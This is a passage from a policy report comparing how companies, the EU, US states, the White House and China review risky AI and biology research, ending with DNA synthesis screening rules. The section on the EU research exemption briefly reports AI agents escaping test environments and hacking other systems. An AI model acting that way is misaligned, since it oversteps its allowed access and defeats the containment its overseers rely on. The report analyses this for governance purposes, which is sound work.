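The choice of test can matter a lot. For example, suppose a new model would speed up medical research enough to save 10,000 lives a year, but has a 1% chance of helping someone carry out an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected harm is 1,000 deaths. If the company spent three months improving its safeguards, it could cut the probability to 0.1% and the expected harm to 100 deaths.

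The delay would prevent 900 expected deaths from an attack but forgo research that would save 2,500 lives. A company that only compares benefits with harms should release the model now, while a company with a ceiling of 0.5% on the probability of such an attack should wait. If the company has overestimated the benefit and the model would save only 3,000 lives a year, the delay would forgo 750 lives and be worthwhile under either test. The decision to release early therefore depends on a forecast of benefits made by the company that would profit from the release.

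A ceiling protects against inflated forecasts, although it can block a release that would do more good than harm. Voluntary US guidance uses both a ceiling and a comparison of benefits and costs. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Developers following the profile compare expected benefits and costs, and decide at each major stage of investment whether to continue. However, if catastrophic risks are present, NIST recommends that developers stop development and deployment until they can manage those risks sufficiently.

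In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), objects to treating a model's risk as fixed. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and safeguard the model, so they should ask how to build it as well as whether to. This resembles the requirement in NTI's guidance to look for a safer way to achieve the same benefit. For a finished model, the safer alternative is often to release it later or to fewer people.

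A company's rules for releasing a model can depend on what its competitors do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model with more than "medium" risk. Under the April 2025 revision, it would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI committed to first confirming that the rival's release had changed the overall danger, and to keeping its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

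The reasoning is sound for a single decision, but across the industry it recreates the unilateralist's curse, because the developer with the most optimistic view of the risk can lower the standard for the rest. It also weakens the protection that the 2021 baseline provides, since developers can again compare their models with a rival's recent release.

### Promises that companies can revise

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that commitment, and the company now publishes safety goals and reports that estimate the risk from all its deployed models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, considered the new reports valuable but noted that they still rely largely on what the company discloses about itself.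 GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic issued four more versions by July. Most of the changes were small, but they would complicate mutual recognition. A funder or regulator that wanted to accept Anthropic's review in place of its own would need to know which version the company had applied and whether the next one would still meet its own requirements.

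A revision in effect since April 2026 strengthened outside scrutiny of Anthropic's risk reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an external review of a report and must approve the reviewers. Managers therefore cannot choose a sympathetic reviewer on their own, although the trust is part of the company's governance and not a public authority.

Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It did so nine months after dropping its formal promise to pause, so a weaker written commitment does not always mean less restraint. But Anthropic can end the pause when it likes, and a pause in general release need not stop a developer from giving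 a model to selected customers or using it internally.

### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns parts of this process into law. It applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and adds duties for those with "systemic risk", meaning the potential for large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

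The Act does not specify how to carry out these duties. Independent experts drafted a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which was published in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model.

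A signatory to the EU code must set acceptance criteria for each risk in advance. It normally defines tiers of capability, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and explains what would make the risk at each tier acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that fail. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The code sets no common limit, so companies can comply with it while accepting different levels of risk.

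A signatory to the EU code sends its conclusions to the European Commission's AI Office in a model report, normally by the time it releases the model. The report describes the model, the evaluations, the safeguards and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk, and the signatory must keep it up to date. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models, and sooner if something undermines its original reasoning. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month.

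Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator after a proper search. In its governance framework, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside input, including from independent evaluators. The published document is a summary of a fuller framework, so this wording does not prove that OpenAI falls short of the code, but the public cannot tell from the summary when outside testing is compulsory.

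The Commission's list of signatories to the EU code in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list. Developers that do not sign must still obey the Act, but they have to show compliance another way. The Commission uses the code to help judge these alternatives, so it works as a common minimum even for companies that reject it.

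For the first year the Commission could not penalise developers of these models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines, as The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No grant-maker described so far can impose a comparable penalty on a developer that pays for its own research.

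### Why biological evaluations are hard to compare

The AI Office can enforce a consistent standard only if companies report results in comparable ways. In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats to measure biological risk. The existing rules leave them considerable discretion over these choices.

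The choice of baseline can change the apparent result. Suppose novices complete 10% of the steps in a harmless laboratory exercise using only the internet, 20% with last year's model and 30% with the new one. A developer that uses the internet as its baseline would report that the new model triples the completion rate, while one that uses last year's model would report an increase of half. Both reports would be accurate, but a regulator comparing them could conclude that the two developers' models posed very different risks.

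GovAI identified two further problems. First, most evaluations are based on the assumption that a company will release a model to the public with its usual safeguards. They cover trusted access programmes less consistently, though these may give approved users, such as vaccine researchers, a version with fewer restrictions. Second, regulators can see little of what companies do when they find new evidence of biological risk, whether before or after release.

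GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five:

1. evaluate the biological risks of trusted access;
2. set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release;
3. report how well safeguards work and how easily users can defeat them;
4. link each capability threshold to a named response;
5. report how much a model helps with biological tasks in a standard format.

The standard format would do most to align requirements because it would let different regulators and funders use the same evidence while making their own decisions. But it would not make two experiments equivalent if one company tested biology students for a week and another tested the public for an hour. In June, GovAI called for a common standard for evaluating safeguards against biological misuse, where the same problem arises.

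A company's promises would be easier to check if it linked each capability threshold to a specific response. OpenAI does this in its voluntary Preparedness Framework, where a Critical model triggers a halt in development until suitable safeguards exist. The governance framework it wrote for regulators has similar capability tiers but does not link each one to a specific response.

Trusted access deserves separate testing because it changes both the risks and the benefits of a model. Approved scientists may gain more from a less restricted version, and identity checks can reduce misuse, but a stolen account would help an attacker more than the public version would. Developers could carry out some of GovAI's recommendations immediately, but other recommendations need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised code.

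### The dispute over research

The AI Act has two exemptions for research. One, noted earlier under Horizon Europe, covers models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market, so a company can experiment without first completing all the paperwork for a product.

The second exemption became contentious in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contained and tested their models, and that some lawyers argued the exemption put such testing outside the law's scope. Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

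The companies' defenders can argue from the Act's text that a developer whose unreleased model escapes during a test has not yet put it on the market, and that the Act generally does not apply to testing before that point. This exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

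The opposing argument starts with the duties of developers whose models pose systemic risk. They must assess risks from a model's development as well as its use, and signatories to the code agree to manage risk throughout a model's life. Many of those precautions would do little if they began only at release. Companies also often test new systems built on models they have already released, so those models are already on the market.

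If the exemption covers dangerous tests of unreleased models, European review becomes mainly a check on release, and a developer could keep its most capable model for internal use without completing a review. If the exemption does not cover these tests, the Commission will have to decide when ordinary research becomes risky enough to regulate. Universities would benefit from a narrow definition, because a broad one could also affect academic experiments.

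### The laws of California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, and must review it every year. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessment and the role of any outside evaluators.

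The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a higher threshold, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI therefore assesses risk against two standards, and a danger that could kill 200 people meets only the law's definition.

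In California, a large developer that violates its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state does not decide whether a model is safe enough or require companies to show that its benefits exceed its risks. The penalty gives legal force to commitments that were previously voluntary, but it also gives companies a reason to make them vague, because a promise to halt development at a defined threshold is easier to break, and to prosecute, than a promise to exercise judgement.

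Companies must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. The office may instead accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict. This limited form of mutual recognition therefore avoids the usual danger of a laxer reviewer.

New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a substantive test that the state could have enforced in court. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she secured amendments that replaced the prohibition with duties modelled on California's.

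The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Because the two states now require much the same framework, a company can prepare one document for both and adopt the faster deadline everywhere.

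OpenAI already uses a single governance framework for California and the EU. It takes its four risk categories from the European code and its figures for severe harm from California's law. The company did this harmonisation itself, without any agreement between governments. The single framework reduces paperwork, but the two authorities have very different powers over it. The Commission can challenge the company's conclusion that a risk is acceptable, whereas California mainly checks that the company published its method and followed it.

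Laws that rely on computing thresholds may also lose coverage over time, because more efficient training methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework does not depend on such thresholds, so it can apply to models that the laws miss.

### The White House accord

The federal government has no equivalent law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Vice President JD Vance presented the accord as a way to work with companies instead of regulating them, according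 to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

On December 3, the administration set dates for the first steps. Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors may have to apply. Early hiring could help if the auditors contribute practical experience to the standards, but their first contracts may need revision.

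The accord also does not define who is qualified to audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation. The concern is still reasonable, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one. The European code at least requires evaluators to be independent and suitably qualified.

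An auditor of internal controls can rigorously check that a company ran the tests it promised, recorded the results and sent them to the right people. The auditor need not decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking, which is the central question in a risk-benefit review. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

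The accord could become more demanding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Amodei has proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits. It would also place evaluators inside companies with employee-like access, limit the use of AI to improve itself without human direction, and control the pace of frontier development. Embedded evaluators could see how a company reached its decision, which an auditor reading the final documents might miss. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei writes that the accord encourages similar steps elsewhere.

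The accord includes only six American companies and binds none of them until Congress acts. It could still set a useful common minimum for them, particularly for Meta and Nvidia, which were not on the Commission's first list of code signatories.

### Biological models outside the rules

The rules for general-purpose models do not cover many specialised biological models. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer a practical test for whether a model is general-purpose. The model must have taken more than 10^23 operations to train, and it must be able to generate language, or images or video from text. A model that generates protein or DNA sequences normally fails the second condition, regardless of its size.

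The test is only indicative, and the Commission could still decide that an unusually versatile biological model meets the Act's broader definition. The guidelines sensibly spare developers of narrow tools, such as weather models, from rules written for chatbots. But language is a poor indicator of biological danger. A chatbot with modest knowledge of biology can fall under the Act while a powerful tool for designing genomes does not. The Act can treat only general-purpose models as having systemic risk, so none of the safety duties apply to a specialised model that isn't classed as general-purpose.

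The genome model Evo 2 illustrates the gap. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, released it in February 2025 with partners including Nvidia and Stanford. The developers trained it on DNA from across the tree of life, using about 2 × 10^24 operations. That is one-fiftieth of California's threshold. It is twenty times the figure in the Commission's guidelines, but the model produces DNA sequences instead of language. The 2026 US funding policy exempts purely computational work from its ban, so even a federal grant would not necessarily have changed the outcome.

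Arc and its partners therefore reviewed the project themselves. They recognised that a model of this kind could be misused, so they left some viral data out of its training. They then tested the model and found that it performed poorly on the excluded data, as intended. They published the weights, code and training data so that other scientists could check and build on the work.

The developers thus considered the danger before training, when they could still change the data. That is earlier than most company frameworks require for biological risk. The model also has substantial benefits, because researchers can use it to help identify mutations that cause disease. However, leaving viruses out of the data makes the model less useful to scientists who study those viruses to protect people from them.

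No common standard existed for how much data to exclude, so the developers had to decide for themselves and judge whether the exclusion justified open release. Researchers have since proposed tiers of biological data with different levels of access. As in the CEPI example, users could undo the exclusion with further training. An outside reviewer might have accepted that risk in return for open science, or might have asked Arc to begin with managed access and open the model later.

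Arc did not need anyone's approval for that choice. Stanford's panelists often found risks that applicants had missed. Arc's developers were more specialised than those applicants and may have missed fewer risks, but they could test only for dangers they had thought of.

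## China's ethics review of science and AI

In China, an institute planning to build a model like Evo 2 would probably need an ethics committee's approval before starting work. National rules in force since December 1, 2023 require ethics review of research that could threaten health, the environment or public order, even if it involves no human volunteers. They apply to companies as well as universities. Ten bodies, including the science ministry, the health commission and a committee of the Central Military Commission, issued the rules. A second set of measures, issued in 2026, adapts the review system to AI.

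### Who needs a committee

China's 2023 rules make universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies responsible for reviewing their own work, according to *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. An organisation must set up a committee if it works in a field such as life sciences, medicine or AI and its research involves "sensitive" ethical areas. The rules do not define "sensitive", so a company has some freedom to decide that it needs no committee. A company without one must commission another organisation's committee to review any project that requires review.

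A committee has at least seven members and must include scientists in the relevant field, specialists in subjects such as ethics and law, both men and women, and people from other organisations. The project leader first assesses the risks, then applies to the committee if the project falls within the rules. As in the British funders' system, a researcher who overlooks a danger may never ask for a review. Applicants must explain how they will announce their results, so the committee can consider publication before the research begins.

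### What the committee weighs

The committee must find that a project has scientific and social value, that its risks are reasonable relative to its benefits, and that its plans for controlling risks and handling emergencies would work. For projects involving algorithms, it also considers fairness, transparency, reliability and controllability. The "reasonable" standard appears less strict than UKRI's requirement that benefits significantly outweigh risks. Applicants must explain why the project is necessary, but the committee does not have to ask whether safer research could achieve the same result.

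At least five members must attend a review meeting, and any decision needs the support of two-thirds of those present, which means four votes when five attend. If each member independently errs 10% of the time, as in the earlier examples, a five-member meeting would approve only about 0.05% of hazardous projects but fail to approve 8% of good ones. The voting rule offers much less protection if members make the same mistake, as colleagues who share an employer may well do.

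The committee normally decides within 30 days. It then checks each approved project about once a year and can suspend or stop it. In an emergency such as an epidemic, it should finish its review within 72 hours, and the rules forbid organisations from using an emergency as an excuse to lower standards.

### The second review by outside experts

Seven kinds of research need a second review after the organisation's own committee has approved them. Four are biological or medical:

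- creating new species that could significantly affect people or the environment;
- putting human stem cells into animal embryos and developing them into animals;
- basic research on altering the genes of human eggs, sperm or early embryos;
- clinical studies of implanted brain-computer interfaces for neurological and mental illness.

The other three concern AI and related systems:

- systems that join people with machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
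- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks.

A provincial authority or national ministry appoints the second panel, which includes at least five leading scientists in the field and specialists in areas such as ethics and law. Members of the committee that carried out the first review cannot serve on it. Two-thirds of the whole panel must agree, normally within 30 days. The panel judges whether the first opinion was lawful and reasonable, taking into account "the actual situation of China's S&T development". That wording could lead a panel to tolerate more risk in a field where China is trying to catch up.

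The list covers some dangers better than others. An algorithm that selects news for millions of readers could need a second review, but a model that designs viral proteins fits none of the items unless officials count its designs as new species. The list also omits research that makes an existing virus more transmissible, a central concern of the American policy, so an organisation's own committee may be the only ethics reviewer of such a project. China's Biosecurity Law covers pathogen research separately, but *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology* describes ethics review as the key to the country's oversight of dual-use research.

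### The 2026 measures for AI

The industry ministry and nine other departments adopted the AI measures on March 20, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026). The departments published the measures in early April, with immediate effect. The measures remain in force, although officials still call them a trial. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) includes an unofficial translation of the full text.

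Applicants must describe their algorithms, data sources, testing methods and expected users. Reviewers then consider six subjects:

1. human well-being, including whether the risks are reasonable given the benefits;
2. fairness, including the choice of training data;
3. controllability and reliability;
4. transparency and explainability;
5. accountability, including records that let others trace what happened;
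6. privacy.

Under the third heading, for example, reviewers consider whether users can intervene in a system's operation and whether the developer has a plan to monitor it.

Geopolitechs interprets the measures as requiring a committee at every university, institute and company that develops AI. The drafting history gives this reading some support. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation, reports that the draft required committees only "where conditions permit" and that the final text dropped this phrase. But the final text also refers back to the 2023 rule, which limits the duty to sensitive research, so a company that makes parcel-sorting software, for example, may still not need a committee.

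Organisations that cannot do their own reviews, such as small companies that lack specialists, can hire a new kind of body called an ethics service centre. A centre that does a project's first review cannot also do its second. But the measures do not require an organisation to use a particular centre, so an applicant could look for a lenient one.

The list for second reviews contains the same three kinds of system as in 2023. A project may be exempt if it already needs registration or approval under China's rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, and those rules include ethical requirements. The exemption avoids duplicate reviews but could remove outside ethics experts from decisions about some of the most widely used systems, such as public chatbots.

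Many practical details are still unsettled. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot programme in provinces with national AI innovation zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Concordia AI writes that two state-affiliated institutes plan to develop standards for risk assessment, review procedures and reviewers' skills.

### One system for funders and developers

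China applies the same committee procedure whether the government, a foundation or a company pays for the work, so a developer cannot avoid it by turning down a grant. In the United States, whether the policy on dangerous biology applies depends mainly on federal funding, and Europe has separate rules for grant applicants and AI developers.

China's review also starts earlier than most company reviews elsewhere, because developers need approval before starting any project the measures cover. At that point, the committee can still influence the training data, but it has no test results to examine.

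The source of funding still affects enforcement. If a violation involves a government-funded project, the agency that manages the project organises the investigation. A government funder therefore keeps some responsibility for enforcement, but it does not need a separate ethics procedure to cover the researchers.

Two companies could follow the same procedure, propose the same model and receive opposite decisions from their own committees, so the unilateralist's curse can operate within China too. The second review reduces this danger for projects on the list, but its decisions may still vary by province, because only state-owned companies under central control and institutions directly under central bodies apply to national ministries.

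### Independence and enforcement

The best evidence on how ethics committees work comes from medicine, where China has required them for much longer. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* dates national rules for medical ethics review to 2007. *An ethical framework for human genomic enhancement in China* reports that committees still lack a unifying standard and depend on their hospitals for daily operations, which makes their independence hard to guarantee.

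AI committees have a similar weakness, because the company that must ensure a committee's independence must also provide its staff, offices and budget. Members from outside the company may help, but the rules set no minimum number. Sichuan, Shandong, Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing have explored regional medical review centres that are independent of the institutions they review. The AI service centres could offer the same independence, unless they come to depend on fees from repeat customers.

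The most notorious failure of Chinese ethics review involved the scientist He Jiankui, who announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018. Chinese investigators later concluded that the ethics approval was forged. China has since made it a crime to implant gene-edited embryos illegally. The 2023 rules also require organisations to enter their ethics committees in a national register, and to add each project on the second-review list within 30 days of approval. These records make a forged approval easier to detect, but they do not prevent a real committee from being too lenient.

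Neither the 2023 rules nor the 2026 measures contain their own scale of fines. The 2023 rules prohibit forging an approval, starting without one and going beyond the approved work, but leave the penalties to other laws. The 2026 measures rely on existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress for penalties. Organisations investigate their own violations first, but a higher authority takes over if the organisation itself or its leaders are suspected.

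Each organisation must report on its committee's work by the end of March every year. The government could use these reports to find committees that never refuse anything, but the rules do not require it to publish the reports. The rules call for openness about review procedures but not about individual decisions. *An ethical framework for human genomic enhancement in China* proposes a searchable online register of review outcomes. Such a register would help committees treat similar cases alike and let outsiders question the results, as Rappert did with British funders.

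### Research with foreign partners

An international project under the 2023 rules must also pass any ethics review that the foreign partner's country requires. The AI measures have no provision on this, but they apply the 2023 rules to matters they do not cover, so the same requirement should apply to AI.

A study planned jointly by a Chinese and a German university would therefore need approval in both countries, and a refusal in either could stop it. This does more than Horizon Europe's legality test to prevent researchers from moving a project to avoid strict rules, but it also gives each country a chance to reject a good project by mistake.

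The requirement adds no further review when the partner's country does not mandate any, as is the case for most American research on algorithms. A Chinese committee might then be the only ethics reviewer of a joint project.

Both sets of measures allow organisations working on a joint project to recognise one another's reviews, and neither explicitly limits this to Chinese organisations. A Chinese committee might therefore be able to accept a foreign partner's review, although a Chinese approval cannot replace a review that a foreign government requires. Clearer guidance on whether Chinese committees can accept foreign reviews would spare applicants some duplication.

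Ethics approval does not remove other legal barriers. Smuggling human genetic material is a crime in China, which matters to any partner who hopes to sequence Chinese samples abroad. The US bar on funding entities of concern applies no matter how careful the Chinese review was.

### Plans for an AI law and life-cycle standards

China has no comprehensive AI law. On November 3, 2026, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that China would speed up work on one. The official also promised faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, together with safety standards and ethical norms for AI's whole life cycle (Caixin, 2026).

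The government had announced similar plans before. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) described them in May, and TMTPost reported in July that the planning agency would speed up work on the law. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the legislature included AI in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft appeared. A recent amendment to the Cybersecurity Law endorses ethical governance of AI but sets no detailed duties for companies.

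A comprehensive law could define which research is sensitive, set specific penalties and give the trial measures a firmer legal basis. Its effect would depend on which model legislators choose. Concordia AI describes three drafts by groups of legal scholars. The newest, a 13-page draft from Nanjing University, would ban some uses of AI, such as large-scale unlawful surveillance, and leave most details to later regulations. Under such a law, committees might work much as they do now until ministries wrote new rules. Two articles in state media in April opposed any single law, arguing that it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology.

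Life-cycle standards could affect committees sooner. Committees now approve a plan and then check the project at intervals, with few common criteria for what to examine. With standards for data, testing, release and monitoring, they would know what evidence to expect at each stage. China's main AI safety standards body has started on part of this work. Its report on AI agents identified 11 security threats and proposed eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years.

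### Whether foreign reviewers could rely on the results

Geopolitechs finds the six Chinese criteria broadly in line with the EU AI Act and the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, though they put more emphasis on control and risk prevention. Much of an applicant's evidence would also be useful to reviewers abroad. A European reviewer could use the same description of the training data, test of the model's reliability or emergency plan.

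Technical standards may make the evidence used in different countries' reviews more similar. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that China has also worked with other countries on a guideline for risks in generative AI, such as deepfakes and poisoned models. The figure of 78 comes from a Chinese regulator and does not show how many foreign companies use the standards. Still, according to Sina, China's planning agency called in November for countries to develop safety standards together, so shared methods are at least official policy.

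The main objection to relying on Chinese ethics reviews is that they also serve political aims. According to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), the draft AI rules required committees to confirm that technology does not undermine "the Communist Party-led social order". The final measures cover risks to public order and list systems that can influence public opinion among those needing a second review. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* cites tests in which leading Chinese models refused or evaded questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang. A European ethics panel might treat such limits as a harm, even if a Chinese reviewer considered them a safeguard.

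This difference matters a great deal for a chatbot but much less for a biological AI model, because governments with opposing politics all want to prevent epidemics. Limited transparency is a problem for both, since a foreign funder that cannot see a committee's reasons cannot tell a careful approval from a lenient one. Committee members need permission to disclose confidential material. Applicants could share their own files, but the funder would then be relying on people who want its money.

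Some Chinese institutions publish assessments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is helping to develop the review standards, invited companies to submit models for safety tests in mid-2026 and planned to publish the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Foreign reviewers could use the results if the methods were clear enough to check. But the tests measure safety and security, so they do not show how an ethics committee weighed a project's benefits against its risks.

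Other countries also make their reviews hard to check. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker on evaluation, verification and accountability than on setting up institutions. The report, whose authors are mostly at Chinese institutions, calls for test evidence that others can compare and review, and for safety commitments that others can check. A foreign funder could use such evidence without accepting the Chinese committee's decision.

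## DNA synthesis screening and the buyers a grant condition misses

Governments have come closer to agreeing on DNA synthesis screening than on any of the reviews described so far. Laboratories order synthetic DNA online by sending a company the sequence they want. A company that screens its orders checks who the customer is and compares each sequence with a set of "sequences of concern", which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If a sequence matches, the company asks whether the customer has a legitimate use for it before shipping.

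DNA synthesis screening checks a digital design before it becomes physical material, so it can catch a dangerous design whether it came from a published paper, a grant-funded AI model or a model that a company trained with its own money. The July 2026 US policy does not cover most computational research, so synthesis is often the first step at which anyone outside the project looks at what a model has designed. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, describe synthetic DNA as an outstanding point of control. They work for Sentinel Bio, one of the three signatories of the Bio Funders' Compact.

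### From advice to a condition on grants

Screening began as a voluntary practice. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and private companies started looking for ways to prevent misuse. In 2006 the NSABB, the US biosecurity advisory board, recommended focusing on the point when a customer orders DNA. Suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol. According to Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, one purpose was to stop customers from trying one supplier after another. Funders face the same problem when rejected applicants can apply elsewhere.

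The US health department issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023. The White House then used the government's buying power to promote screening. Under OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), researchers with federal money would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screened. OSTP expected other research funders to adopt the same condition, and CEPI's biosecurity policy now also covers DNA orders.

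*Providers* (2025), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, explains that suppliers could choose their own screening software under the 2024 framework. They mostly vouched for their own compliance. The purchasing rule was due to start on April 26, 2025. Nine days later, Executive Order 14292 gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* notes that the order was also meant to extend screening to research without federal funding. The replacement came out 15 months late, on November 5, 2026, after the October 13 date for the old framework's stricter second stage had passed.

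### The policy of November 2026

The new policy applies to everyone who receives federal life sciences funding, including subrecipients, such as a second university that does part of a funded project. They must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must:

- send orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, to a screener that NIST has verified;
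- check its customers' identities;
- report flagged orders to the authorities;
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test screeners and suppliers. According to CITI Program, the health and agriculture departments will publish the list of approved suppliers, so a university buyer can look up a company without assessing its screening. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. A new machine must normally block a job until a verified screener has authorised it.

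The penalties resemble those in the July policy on dangerous research, including up to five years without federal funding. The requirements take effect in stages until October 2027.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of an article in Science, reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But Endy warned that NIST has much to do in little time and may not get the money. Under the policy, NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". If NIST verifies screeners slowly, grant holders could reach the October 2027 deadline with few approved suppliers.

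### Whom the policy leaves out

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. The policy says agencies should implement it in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, nothing in the policy enforces that aim. A supplier that sells to both federal grantees and other buyers may screen everyone, but it does not have to.

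*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites an estimate that federally funded organisations make up about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. Another estimate is that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens receives no federal funding. Neither figure is official, and neither shows what share of hazardous orders comes from private buyers.

The condition probably reaches some of those buyers indirectly. For example, a supplier with $10 million in annual sales, a 20% profit margin and screening costs equal to 2% of sales would spend $200,000 a year to screen every customer. If federally funded laboratories account for more than a tenth of its sales, the profit on those sales exceeds that cost, so the supplier earns more by screening everyone than by losing the laboratories' business. A supplier with only private customers has no such business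 to lose, so it can skip screening, save the $200,000 and charge less than competitors that screen.

The US government can also influence suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys about 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. If three-quarters of that goes to federally funded customers, the grant condition directly covers about 22% to 30% of world purchases. A foreign company that wants those sales has to meet American standards, even though the policy gives the government no authority over the company's other customers.

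### The bills in Congress

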